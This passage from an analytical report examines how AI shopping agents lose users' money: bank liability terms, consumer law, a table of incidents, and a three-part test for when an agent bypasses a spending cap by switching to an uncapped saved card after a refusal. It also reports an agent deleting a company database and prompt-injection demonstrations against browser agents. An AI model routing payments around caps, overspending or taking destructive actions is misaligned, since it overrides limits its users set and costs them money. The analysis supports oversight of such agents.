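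According to More, Citigroup's terms also cover an agent that leaks the customer's login, and they let the bank treat whatever other people then do with that login as authorised. Citigroup also says that, subject to applicable law, it need not investigate whether an action went against the customer's instructions.

A bank can't use such a clause to take away a consumer's statutory protection, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act prohibits any agreement that waives the consumer's rights under it. The official commentary on Regulation E also prevents a bank from increasing a customer's liability because the customer was careless, for example by writing a PIN on a debit card. For credit cards, Regulation Z lets a contract reduce the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use but not raise it, except for organisations with ten or more cards. Businesses have less protection, though Article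 4A also limits how far a bank can contract out of its duty to refund unauthorised orders.

The new terms change little in the laptop case, because a consumer who gave the agent a bank login was probably liable already. The terms would matter more if they applied when a thief used a leaked password, but they are most likely to conflict with the law there. The banks seem aware of this, since Chase's website terms preserve its obligations to clients under applicable law and Citigroup's reservation has the same effect.

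The clauses may still discourage people from claiming money the law entitles them to. A customer who has read that they are responsible for everything an agent does may not report a theft, or may accept the bank's first refusal. Wells Fargo and Chase also require arbitration for most disputes. Arbitrators' decisions don't bind courts and often remain private, so courts may take longer to settle the untested questions. Officials believe the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*.

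Customers can protect themselves by withdrawing the agent's permission. Under both regulations, they stop being responsible for a helper's later payments once they tell the bank or issuer that the helper is no longer authorised. Wells Fargo's May terms also give the bank a reasonable opportunity to act on such a notice. With an agent, a phone call may not be enough, because the bank may not be able to tell which logins are the agent's, so the customer should also change the password. National Law Review advises banks to record the agent's name and provider, and to be able to replace credentials and reset registered devices on request.

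### American Express and Link protections

Companies can voluntarily cover losses that the law leaves with the customer. American Express promised in April 2026 to "protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error", in a statement quoted by CBS News. Kiplinger describes American Express as the only card provider with such protection.

American Express's promise about agent errors applies to purchases through agents registered with the company. If an unregistered agent entered an American Express card saved in the browser, the customer would probably have only the ordinary legal protections. The promise doesn't specify a maximum amount or a deadline for claims, and it doesn't define an agent error. Many customers could therefore be ineligible.

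This cover would be most useful if the agent spent $790 on the wrong laptop, which an $800 spending cap would allow. The customer would then need a record showing which model they had asked for.

Cybernews reports that purchases through Meta's Muse come with free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss, price drops and some other problems, but it doesn't name the provider. Muse's wallet payments go through Stripe's Link, so the cover may well depend on paying with Link. If so, it wouldn't apply to an order charged to a card saved at a shop.

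This is closer to ordinary purchase insurance than to cover for agent errors. It would help if the laptop arrived broken or its price fell soon afterwards. It would cover an agent exceeding its budget only if the other covered problems included that, and even then the customer would still bear half of the $2,000.

### UK and EU rules

In the UK and the EU, a customer would probably start by returning the laptop. Consumers there can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. This right applies whether or not the agent followed its instructions. It doesn't cover some purchases that agents commonly make, such as perishable groceries and hotel rooms for fixed dates. US federal law has no general equivalent for online shopping, so American customers depend more on each shop's returns policy.

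Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which new legislation is due to replace, liability for the payment itself depends on whether the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. If not, the bank must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day, though the customer may have to bear up to £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU after a loss or theft. Customers can lose this protection through fraud or gross negligence, and a bank might argue that sharing a password with an agent was grossly negligent. But the bank's record that someone used the right credentials is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

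These rules don't clearly settle the laptop case. A user who approved the order on the bank's screen gave consent, even if the agent had misled them about the product. If the agent had the login and entered the code itself, the bank could argue that the customer had delegated consent to the agent, and the customer could argue that this covered only purchases up to $800.

British credit card users can also claim against their card provider. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the provider jointly liable for the seller's misrepresentation or breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. This would help with a faulty laptop or a fake shop, but not if a genuine shop filled the agent's order correctly. UK banks must also reimburse many people whom fraudsters deceived into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. It is untested whether this applies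 when the fraudster deceived only the victim's agent.

### How legal categories hide losses

Statistics on payment fraud generally count payments that involved a fraudster. They would leave out the laptop order, because the shop was honest and the agent made a mistake. They would also leave out Operator's egg order, which Fowler never agreed to but which involved no fraudster either. If the bank classes a payment as authorised and rejects the claim, it may record a closed dispute but no fraud loss. If the customer accepts the bank's warning and never complains, the bank records only an ordinary purchase.

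To hold a customer liable for a payment, a US bank has to prove that it was authorised, but the usual evidence makes an agent's purchase look genuine. The CFPB suggests that banks investigating a credit card claim compare the purchase with the customer's earlier ones and check where the goods went, among other steps. An agent's order from a usual shop to the customer's home would pass both checks. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (March 2026) further strengthens the bank's position by making its records of a customer's instructions binding unless they contain an obvious error. Those records may include a valid login and an order for $2,000, but not the chat with the $800 limit.

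A claim can also succeed without anyone finding out what happened. The CFPB's commentary allows an issuer to skip the investigation if it doesn't try to hold the cardholder liable. For a $31 grocery order, writing off the charge may cost less than finding out who placed it. The issuer might record the case as ordinary card fraud, and the statistics would then include the loss without showing that an agent was involved.

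If the shop takes the goods back, it might record the return as "ordered by mistake" or "no longer needed", and the card issuer would see only a refund from the shop. A shop's terms, like a bank's, can also treat an agent's purchase as authorised by the customer. Target's terms now do this, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

Agents could make many unwanted purchases even if the reported fraud rate is low. Suppose they make 1,000 unwanted purchases of $100 each. Shops refund 600, customers keep or write off 250, banks reject claims for 100, and issuers refund the last 50 as fraud. The fraud figures would include only $5,000 of the $100,000, and nothing would link that amount to agents. These proportions are invented, and the true ones are unknown.

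Claims under the American Express and Muse protections could give a better count, because customers have to describe what went wrong with an agent's purchase. The claims would still cover only the companies' customers and approved ways of paying.

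## How the cases compare, and which losses would show that caps are bypassed

The documented cases differ in how the agent got access, what limited the loss and who bore it. In the table, "none known" means no published account mentions a spending cap on the agent.

| Case | Channel | Spending cap in force? | Who caused it | What bounded the loss | Who noticed | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
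| Operator's egg order, February 2025 | Shop account with a stored card | No | Agent | Price of the eggs | User, from a card alert | User, $31.43 |
| Guardio's fake Walmart, August 2025 (test) | Stored card in the browser | None known | Agent, at a fake shop | Researchers ran the shop | Researchers | Nobody |
| Comet and the eleven cards, reported December 2025 | Shop account: cards, then loyalty points | None known | Whoever directed the agent, possibly an attacker | HUMAN's block on cards; points balance | HUMAN | Unknown |
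| Davos sponsorship, January 2026 | Messages only | None known | Agent | Organisers accepted less | User | User, about $4,600 |
| Comet and the 1Password vault, March 2026 (demonstration) | Readable credentials | None known | Researchers, as attackers | No payment took place | Researchers | Nobody |
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | Readable credential | No payment to cap | Agent | Railway recovered the data | PocketOS | PocketOS and its customers, in lost time |
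| Cass's paperclip search, 2026 | Account with the model's provider | None known | Agent | Unclear | Owners | Presumably the owners, over $100 |
| Steinberger's voice message | Readable credential | None known | Agent | Price of a short job | User | Presumably the user, a few cents |
| Muse's double hotel booking, September 2026 | Probably the Link wallet | Possibly, on each purchase | Agent | Hotel cancelled one room | User, from a card charge | Apparently nobody, for the second room |
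| Muse on Facebook Marketplace, September 2026 | Messages only | None known | Agent | No reported sale at the low price | User | Nobody |
| Agents in US bank accounts, October 2026 | Logged-in accounts | None known | Mostly customers, through their agents | Banks' blocks | Banks | No confirmed loss |
| Fake-shop orders, reported November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Agents, deceived by the shops | Unknown | Payment companies | Unknown |

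The $8,000 course purchase and the $3,000 furniture order are missing because neither story has an identifiable user.

Controls did little to limit these losses, apart from HUMAN's block on cards and the banks' login blocks. Their small size is therefore poor evidence that the next unwanted purchase will be small.

### Three conditions for a bypass

An agent can lose its user's money through an uncapped channel without bypassing anything. A payment is a bypass only if it meets three conditions:

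1. A spending cap was in force for that agent when it paid.
2. The money moved through a channel that did not check the cap.
3. The cap would have stopped the payment.

The first condition can be hard to establish, because a user may believe they have a cap when they have only a stated limit. In Știrile ProTV's *IA merge la cumpărături în locul nostru*, a Romanian television report, the IT worker Mircea Taune describes setting a spending limit for his agent, which then ordered shampoo and shower gel. The broadcast doesn't say what enforced the limit. If only the agent knew about it, an overspend would have been an ordinary loss.

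For a loss to show that a cap was bypassed, the cap must also have applied to the agent that spent the money. In the British pizza trial, Lloyds enforced the agent's limits. Meta's Muse, which arrived in Britain days later, pays with the customer's bank card there, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026). If Muse overspent on that card, the loss would not show that the Lloyds limits had been bypassed, because they never applied to Muse.

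A card statement may not be enough to check the second condition, because purchases with Link's virtual cards appear there too. Someone has to find out whether the charge came through the wallet.

The third condition requires comparing the payment with every limit in the cap, including any running total. Suppose the grocery customer's $50 is a weekly budget and the agent has already spent $20 through the wallet. A $45 order on the saved card then meets the condition because only $30 of the budget is left, although the same order would have been within the budget at the start of the week.

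A bypass may also be what the user wanted. If the wallet refuses the $83 basket and the user says "just use my card", the payment meets all three conditions for a bypass, but nobody has lost anything. Anyone counting bypasses should count losses separately and record whether the user chose the channel.

### Did the cap cause the switch?

A payment can meet all three conditions even if the cap didn't affect how the agent paid. The agent may use the saved card because the shop's page offers it first, and would have done so even without the wallet. The developer may also have chosen the payment method, a risk that NatWest and other banks raised in September, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). A developer that wants purchases to succeed has a motive to choose the method that fails least often.

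The strongest evidence that the cap caused a bypass is a log in which the capped channel declines a payment and the agent then switches to another. In the grocery example, the log would show the wallet declining $83 at 10:02 and the agent ordering the same basket on the saved card at 10:03, with no message from the user in between. If two days had passed, or the basket had changed, the evidence would be much weaker.

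Even a clear log doesn't show whether the agent would have used the saved card without a refusal. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same $83 basket and the same saved card many times, with a $50 cap in half the runs and a $150 cap in the other half. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent used the saved card in 60 of 200 runs with the lower cap and 20 of 200 with the higher one. About 20 of the 60 bypasses would then reflect a habit of using the saved card, and the refusal would have caused the other 40.

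The remedy depends on the cause. If agents use saved cards out of habit, developers can make the wallet the default or remove the cards from the agent's browser. If agents switch because a capped channel declined a payment, their software needs a fixed rule to stop and ask the user whenever that happens.

### Applying the test to the known cases

None of the known cases clearly meets all three conditions. Most fail the first because no cap is known to have applied to the agent. These include the egg order, Guardio's fake shop, the 1Password demonstration, Cass's processing bill and Steinberger's voice message. These cases show what an agent can do with its access, which is relevant to the danger of bypasses, but the agents might have behaved differently under a cap.

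The Davos sponsorship, the Marketplace sale and the PocketOS deletion fail the second condition because the agent moved no money. In the bank-account cases, public reports describe agents logging in and calling customer service, but they don't describe a specific transfer. Some of the fake-shop orders that the payment executives described could have bypassed caps, but the executives did not say how the agents paid.

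HUMAN's Comet case comes closest to the pattern of refusal and switch, but it is weak evidence of how an agent responds to a spending cap. HUMAN was refusing cards it considered suspicious, whatever the amount, which is a fraud control rather than a cap. It is also unclear whether the refusals made the agent switch to points. Kaiserman and colleagues describe the points as a fallback after the cards failed, but the agent had already tried to redeem points during the first purchase attempt, and they don't explain why this worked only later. A person may also have told the agent to use the points.

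The hotel booking is the only case that could reasonably turn out to be a bypass. It would be one if Muse secured the second room with a card outside Link, without approval, because the wallet would have refused the payment. If both bookings went through Link, the overspend happened within the capped channel. Link's log should show which happened. A change to the wallet could prevent an overspend inside it, but not a bypass.

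The absence of confirmed bypasses is weak evidence that agents don't bypass caps, because consumers had few ways to set a cap for most of 2026. The hotel booking is the only known case in which a cap may have been in force, so there was only about one opportunity for a bypass.

### Why capped losses alone can mislead

A wallet company could truthfully report falling losses while its customers lose more money overall. The figures below are invented and assume that 1% of tasks fail in either channel, and that a failure costs $100 with a cap and $2,000 without one.

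| | Capped tasks | Capped losses | Uncapped tasks | Uncapped losses | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 900 | $900 | 100 | $2,000 | $2,900 |
| After 100 tasks move | 800 | $800 | 200 | $4,000 | $4,800 |

The wallet's losses fall by $100 and its failure rate doesn't change, but total losses rise by $1,900. The expected loss is $1 for a capped task and $20 for an uncapped one, so each task that moves from capped to uncapped adds $19 to the total.

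More generally, let *p*₁ and *s*₁ be the failure rate and average loss per failure in the capped channel, and *p*₂ and *s*₂ the same for the uncapped channel. Moving *m* tasks out of the capped channel changes the total loss by *m* × (*p*₂*s*₂ − *p*₁*s*₁). With these losses per failure, the move would increase the total loss unless the uncapped channel failed at most once in 2,000 tasks (0.05%).

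The example probably understates the losses from bypasses in one respect, because it assumes that the tasks that moved are typical. A cap refuses a payment because the price is high or something else doesn't match, and mistakes are likely to be more common among such payments. If the 100 tasks that moved failed 5% of the time, they alone would account for $10,000 in losses, and the total would be $12,800.

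On the other hand, some refused purchases are legitimate. If the customer needed the $83 of groceries, the refusal prevented no loss. A very tight cap causes many such refusals, and each one gives the agent a reason to try the saved card. For a family that usually spends $80 a week on groceries, a $100 cap might protect more money than a $50 one, because the agent could pay for the weekly order from the wallet.

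### Warning events in order of strength

The events below are in order of how strongly they would suggest that agents bypass caps. If they were in order of harm, the last two would probably come first.

1. Agents repeatedly switch to an uncapped channel after a refusal. This would show both the bypass and its likely cause, and it would count even if every purchase were cheap and the shop refunded it. The number of switches means little without the number of refusals. Fifty switches after 100 refusals would be alarming, but 50 after 100,000 would suggest that agents nearly always stop. The pattern would be more convincing if it appeared at several shops and with agents from more than one developer.

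2. Users lose more than their caps allowed. If an agent with a $50 cap costs its user $400 in one purchase, the money very likely went around the cap. The loss alone doesn't show whether the agent reacted to a refusal, used a default or followed the user's own instruction. Several smaller payments inside the capped channel can also add up to more than the user expected, as the hotel bookings nearly did, so someone must check the route before calling the loss a bypass.

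3. Many accounts lose money through one flaw. An attacker who found a working version of Zenity's calendar trick could send the invitation to thousands of people. The total could be large even if each victim lost little. It would be evidence about caps only if some of the victims had them. If those users lost as much on average as users without caps, the caps had given no protection against that attack.

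4. Agents cause losses that nobody can recover, for example through a cryptocurrency transfer or a non-refundable ticket. Such losses would make the problem more serious, but they can occur within a cap, or where the user never set one. On their own they would say little about bypasses.

### What would count against the worry

The best reassurance would be a low loss rate across many tasks in uncapped channels. A small sample can't provide it, because even if 1% of uncapped tasks fail, a sample of 100 will contain no failures about 37% of the time.

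A common rule of thumb says that if *n* independent tasks produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 100 tasks without a loss, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, where the invented example breaks even, a study would need about 6,000 tasks without a loss. Someone would also have to check every task, and the tasks would have to include the expensive purchases, on which a failure costs most.

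If wallet companies logged thousands of refusals and the agents almost always stopped and went back to the user, saved cards would still be a risk, but caps would not be pushing purchases onto them. Likewise, if spending on saved cards fell when customers set up a capped wallet and stayed down after the wallet refused payments, the wallet would be replacing uncapped purchases rather than pushing purchases onto saved cards.

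Low losses inside capped channels would be weak evidence that caps are not being bypassed, as the worked example shows. A low number of disputes would also be weak evidence, unless the people counting them could tell which purchases agents had made.

### The records needed, and who holds them

| Record | Who holds it | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| The cap, the running total and each refusal | Wallet company or other credential provider | Whether a cap was in force and would have stopped the payment |
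| The user's messages and the agent's actions | Agent's developer | Whether the agent switched, and whether the user told it to |
| The order, the means of payment and any return | Shop | Which channel paid, and what the user got back |
| The charge, any dispute and its outcome | Card issuer and network | How much the user finally lost |
| What the user wanted | User | Whether the purchase was a loss at all |

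The agent's developer is probably in the best position to find a switch. Its log may contain both the wallet's error and the agent's next click, so it could identify possible switches without anyone else's data. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* had pointed out that Matt Robb's screenshots alone could not show what he had permitted Muse to do, and Meta's records later settled that question. But a developer may not want to publish a count of its own agent's bypasses.

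Shops could also detect some switches between cards. If a virtual card fails at the checkout because the total has risen, and the agent then selects the saved card on the same page, the shop or its payment processor has a record of both events. The two cards may be easy to tell apart, because Link's virtual cards count as commercial cards, according to Mint. But people also try a second card when the first one fails, so the shop would need to know which customers were using an agent.

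Visa's rules for agent payments, described in Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, already require some of this record-keeping, but it is unclear whether they cover an order the same agent places with a card saved at a shop. Companies may also lack access to one another's records. Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* advises businesses to check whether their contracts entitle them to the agent logs they would need in a dispute, and predicts that retailers will see the problem first in returns and chargebacks.

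The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports that Chargebacks911, a dispute-management company, recommends recording an agent's behaviour throughout a transaction instead of only at checkout. The company sells a product that does this, but the advice applies here because a log that starts at the shop's checkout would miss an earlier refusal by the wallet.

ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises users to save their instructions, spending limits and approvals along with their receipts. This is the one record nobody else has, and it would help with an individual dispute, but few people will keep it for a $31 grocery order.

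### What issuers, regulators and databases publish

Published dispute totals are too broad to reveal a problem with agents. Maruccia reports in *Visa processed 106 million disputes last year* that Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. The increase averages about 4.6 million disputes a year. The total does not separate agents' purchases from people's. If agents caused 0.4% of disputes, matching Bain's estimate of their share of online purchases, they would account for about 424,000. Doubling that number would add less than a tenth of an average year's growth, which is too little to notice in the total.

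In a more specific statement in October 2026, American Express said it had not seen an increase in disputes linked to agents' purchases, according to Infobae and Inc. Russia. The company was promoting a system to prevent such disputes, so it had no obvious reason to play them down. But it can count only the disputes it knows involve agents.

Mastercard could eventually publish something more useful, a dispute rate for each agent. Matthew Driver, one of its executives, says in Business Standard's *In an AI world, compromised security will lead to fraud* that the network monitors 18 or 19 variables for agents, and he mentions whether a particular agent leads to more disputes. The rate would depend on a register of agents, so it would probably cover capped channels much better than stored cards.

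Regulators have not supplied the missing evidence. The OCC's framework for examiners doesn't require banks to count what customers lose through their own agents. Media Drum World, citing WIRED, reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority suggested testing Muse in its sandbox, a supervised trial programme, before the British launch, and that Meta declined. The regulator's head of innovation said that such tests take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told it about the launch only a month earlier. Meta says it "engaged constructively" with regulators. A joint test could have checked what Muse does when a payment is refused but a saved card is within reach, which the public record doesn't show.

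Incident databases are better at recording that something happened than at measuring how often it happens. The AI Incident Database classifies *Incident 1028*, its entry on the egg order, by risk, cause, timing and intent, but the entry has no field for the payment channel or a spending cap. The database also groups later incidents with the same system, cause and harm under the first one as "variants". If an agent made the same unwanted purchase for 500 people, the list might still show one incident. That would hide the repetition that makes the strongest warning event informative.

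In the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* labels Zenity's work on Comet an incident that led to direct harm. An AI system wrote the justification for that label. A researcher who used the monitor's labels to count losses would therefore include a demonstration with no known victim.

Surveys and risk lists can't replace these counts, because they measure what people fear. A survey by the payments company NMI found that 60% of respondents were concerned about agents overspending, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* lists agents exceeding spending limits among the risks that worry banks.

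### Are the losses small and refundable?

Some evidence supports the optimistic view. The most that any identified user is known to have paid a shop for an unwanted agent purchase is still Fowler's $31.43. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money through the agents that US banks detected in October 2026. If losses stayed this small as agents became more common, the time agents save might be worth a few bad grocery orders.

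One reply is that agents haven't yet made enough purchases for large losses to appear. OpenAI began to close ChatGPT's Instant Checkout in March 2026, six months after its launch, because few people used it, according to The Daily Upside's *Why American Express Doesn’t Fear an Agentic AI Shop-ocalypse*. Only 24% of consumers told PYMNTS's researchers that they would let an agent both shop and pay, and agents still made few card purchases in November. But agent activity can grow quickly. HUMAN measured a 70-fold rise in agents' web traffic between January and December 2025, though most of that traffic was presumably not shopping.

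But even a low volume of agent purchases could reveal large losses. People place tens of billions of online orders a year, so Bain's 0.4% would mean tens of millions of purchases by agents at an annual rate. If one in 100,000 of those had wrongly cost its user more than $1,000, there would be hundreds of victims a year, and some of them would presumably have taken a card statement to a journalist or a court. No such person has come forward, which is mild evidence that large, obvious losses are rarer than that, at least in the kinds of purchase that Bain could count. Its estimate may well miss many purchases in which an agent used a stored card and looked like the customer.

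The other reply, that detection is poor, applies mainly to smaller losses. A bank may not recognise an agent, but a customer will usually notice a missing $2,000. An extra $30 on a grocery bill is easier to overlook, and the customer may not bother to complain. If such overspends are common, the total could be large without any single case attracting attention. The legal categories described earlier would also keep many of them out of the fraud figures.

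The evidence that losses are refundable is much weaker than the evidence that they are small. In none of the known cases did a card issuer refund the user. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter of Nametag describes a "new refund trap" for customers who authorise an agent. Chase has warned customers that authorised transactions may not be reversible, according to Black Enterprise.

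The promised protections are also narrower than they sound. American Express says it will cover agent errors "in the future", and customers will first have to try to return the goods where possible. According to Media Drum World, the British consumer group Which? says it is not yet known whether Section 75 and chargeback rights apply to purchases made through an AI platform. By contrast, TrueLayer's Simoneschi reportedly confirmed that existing buyer protection would apply to the capped pizza payment if the agent ordered the wrong product. If those positions hold, a buyer whose agent bypasses the cap could lose some protection as well as the spending limit.

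The evidence so far gives some reason to think that very large losses are rare, but little reason to expect a refund when one occurs. It shows almost nothing about whether agents bypass caps, because few of the purchases it covers involved an agent with a cap. That will change as more people connect capped wallets to agents that also control a browser, and refusals like the one for the $83 basket become routine.
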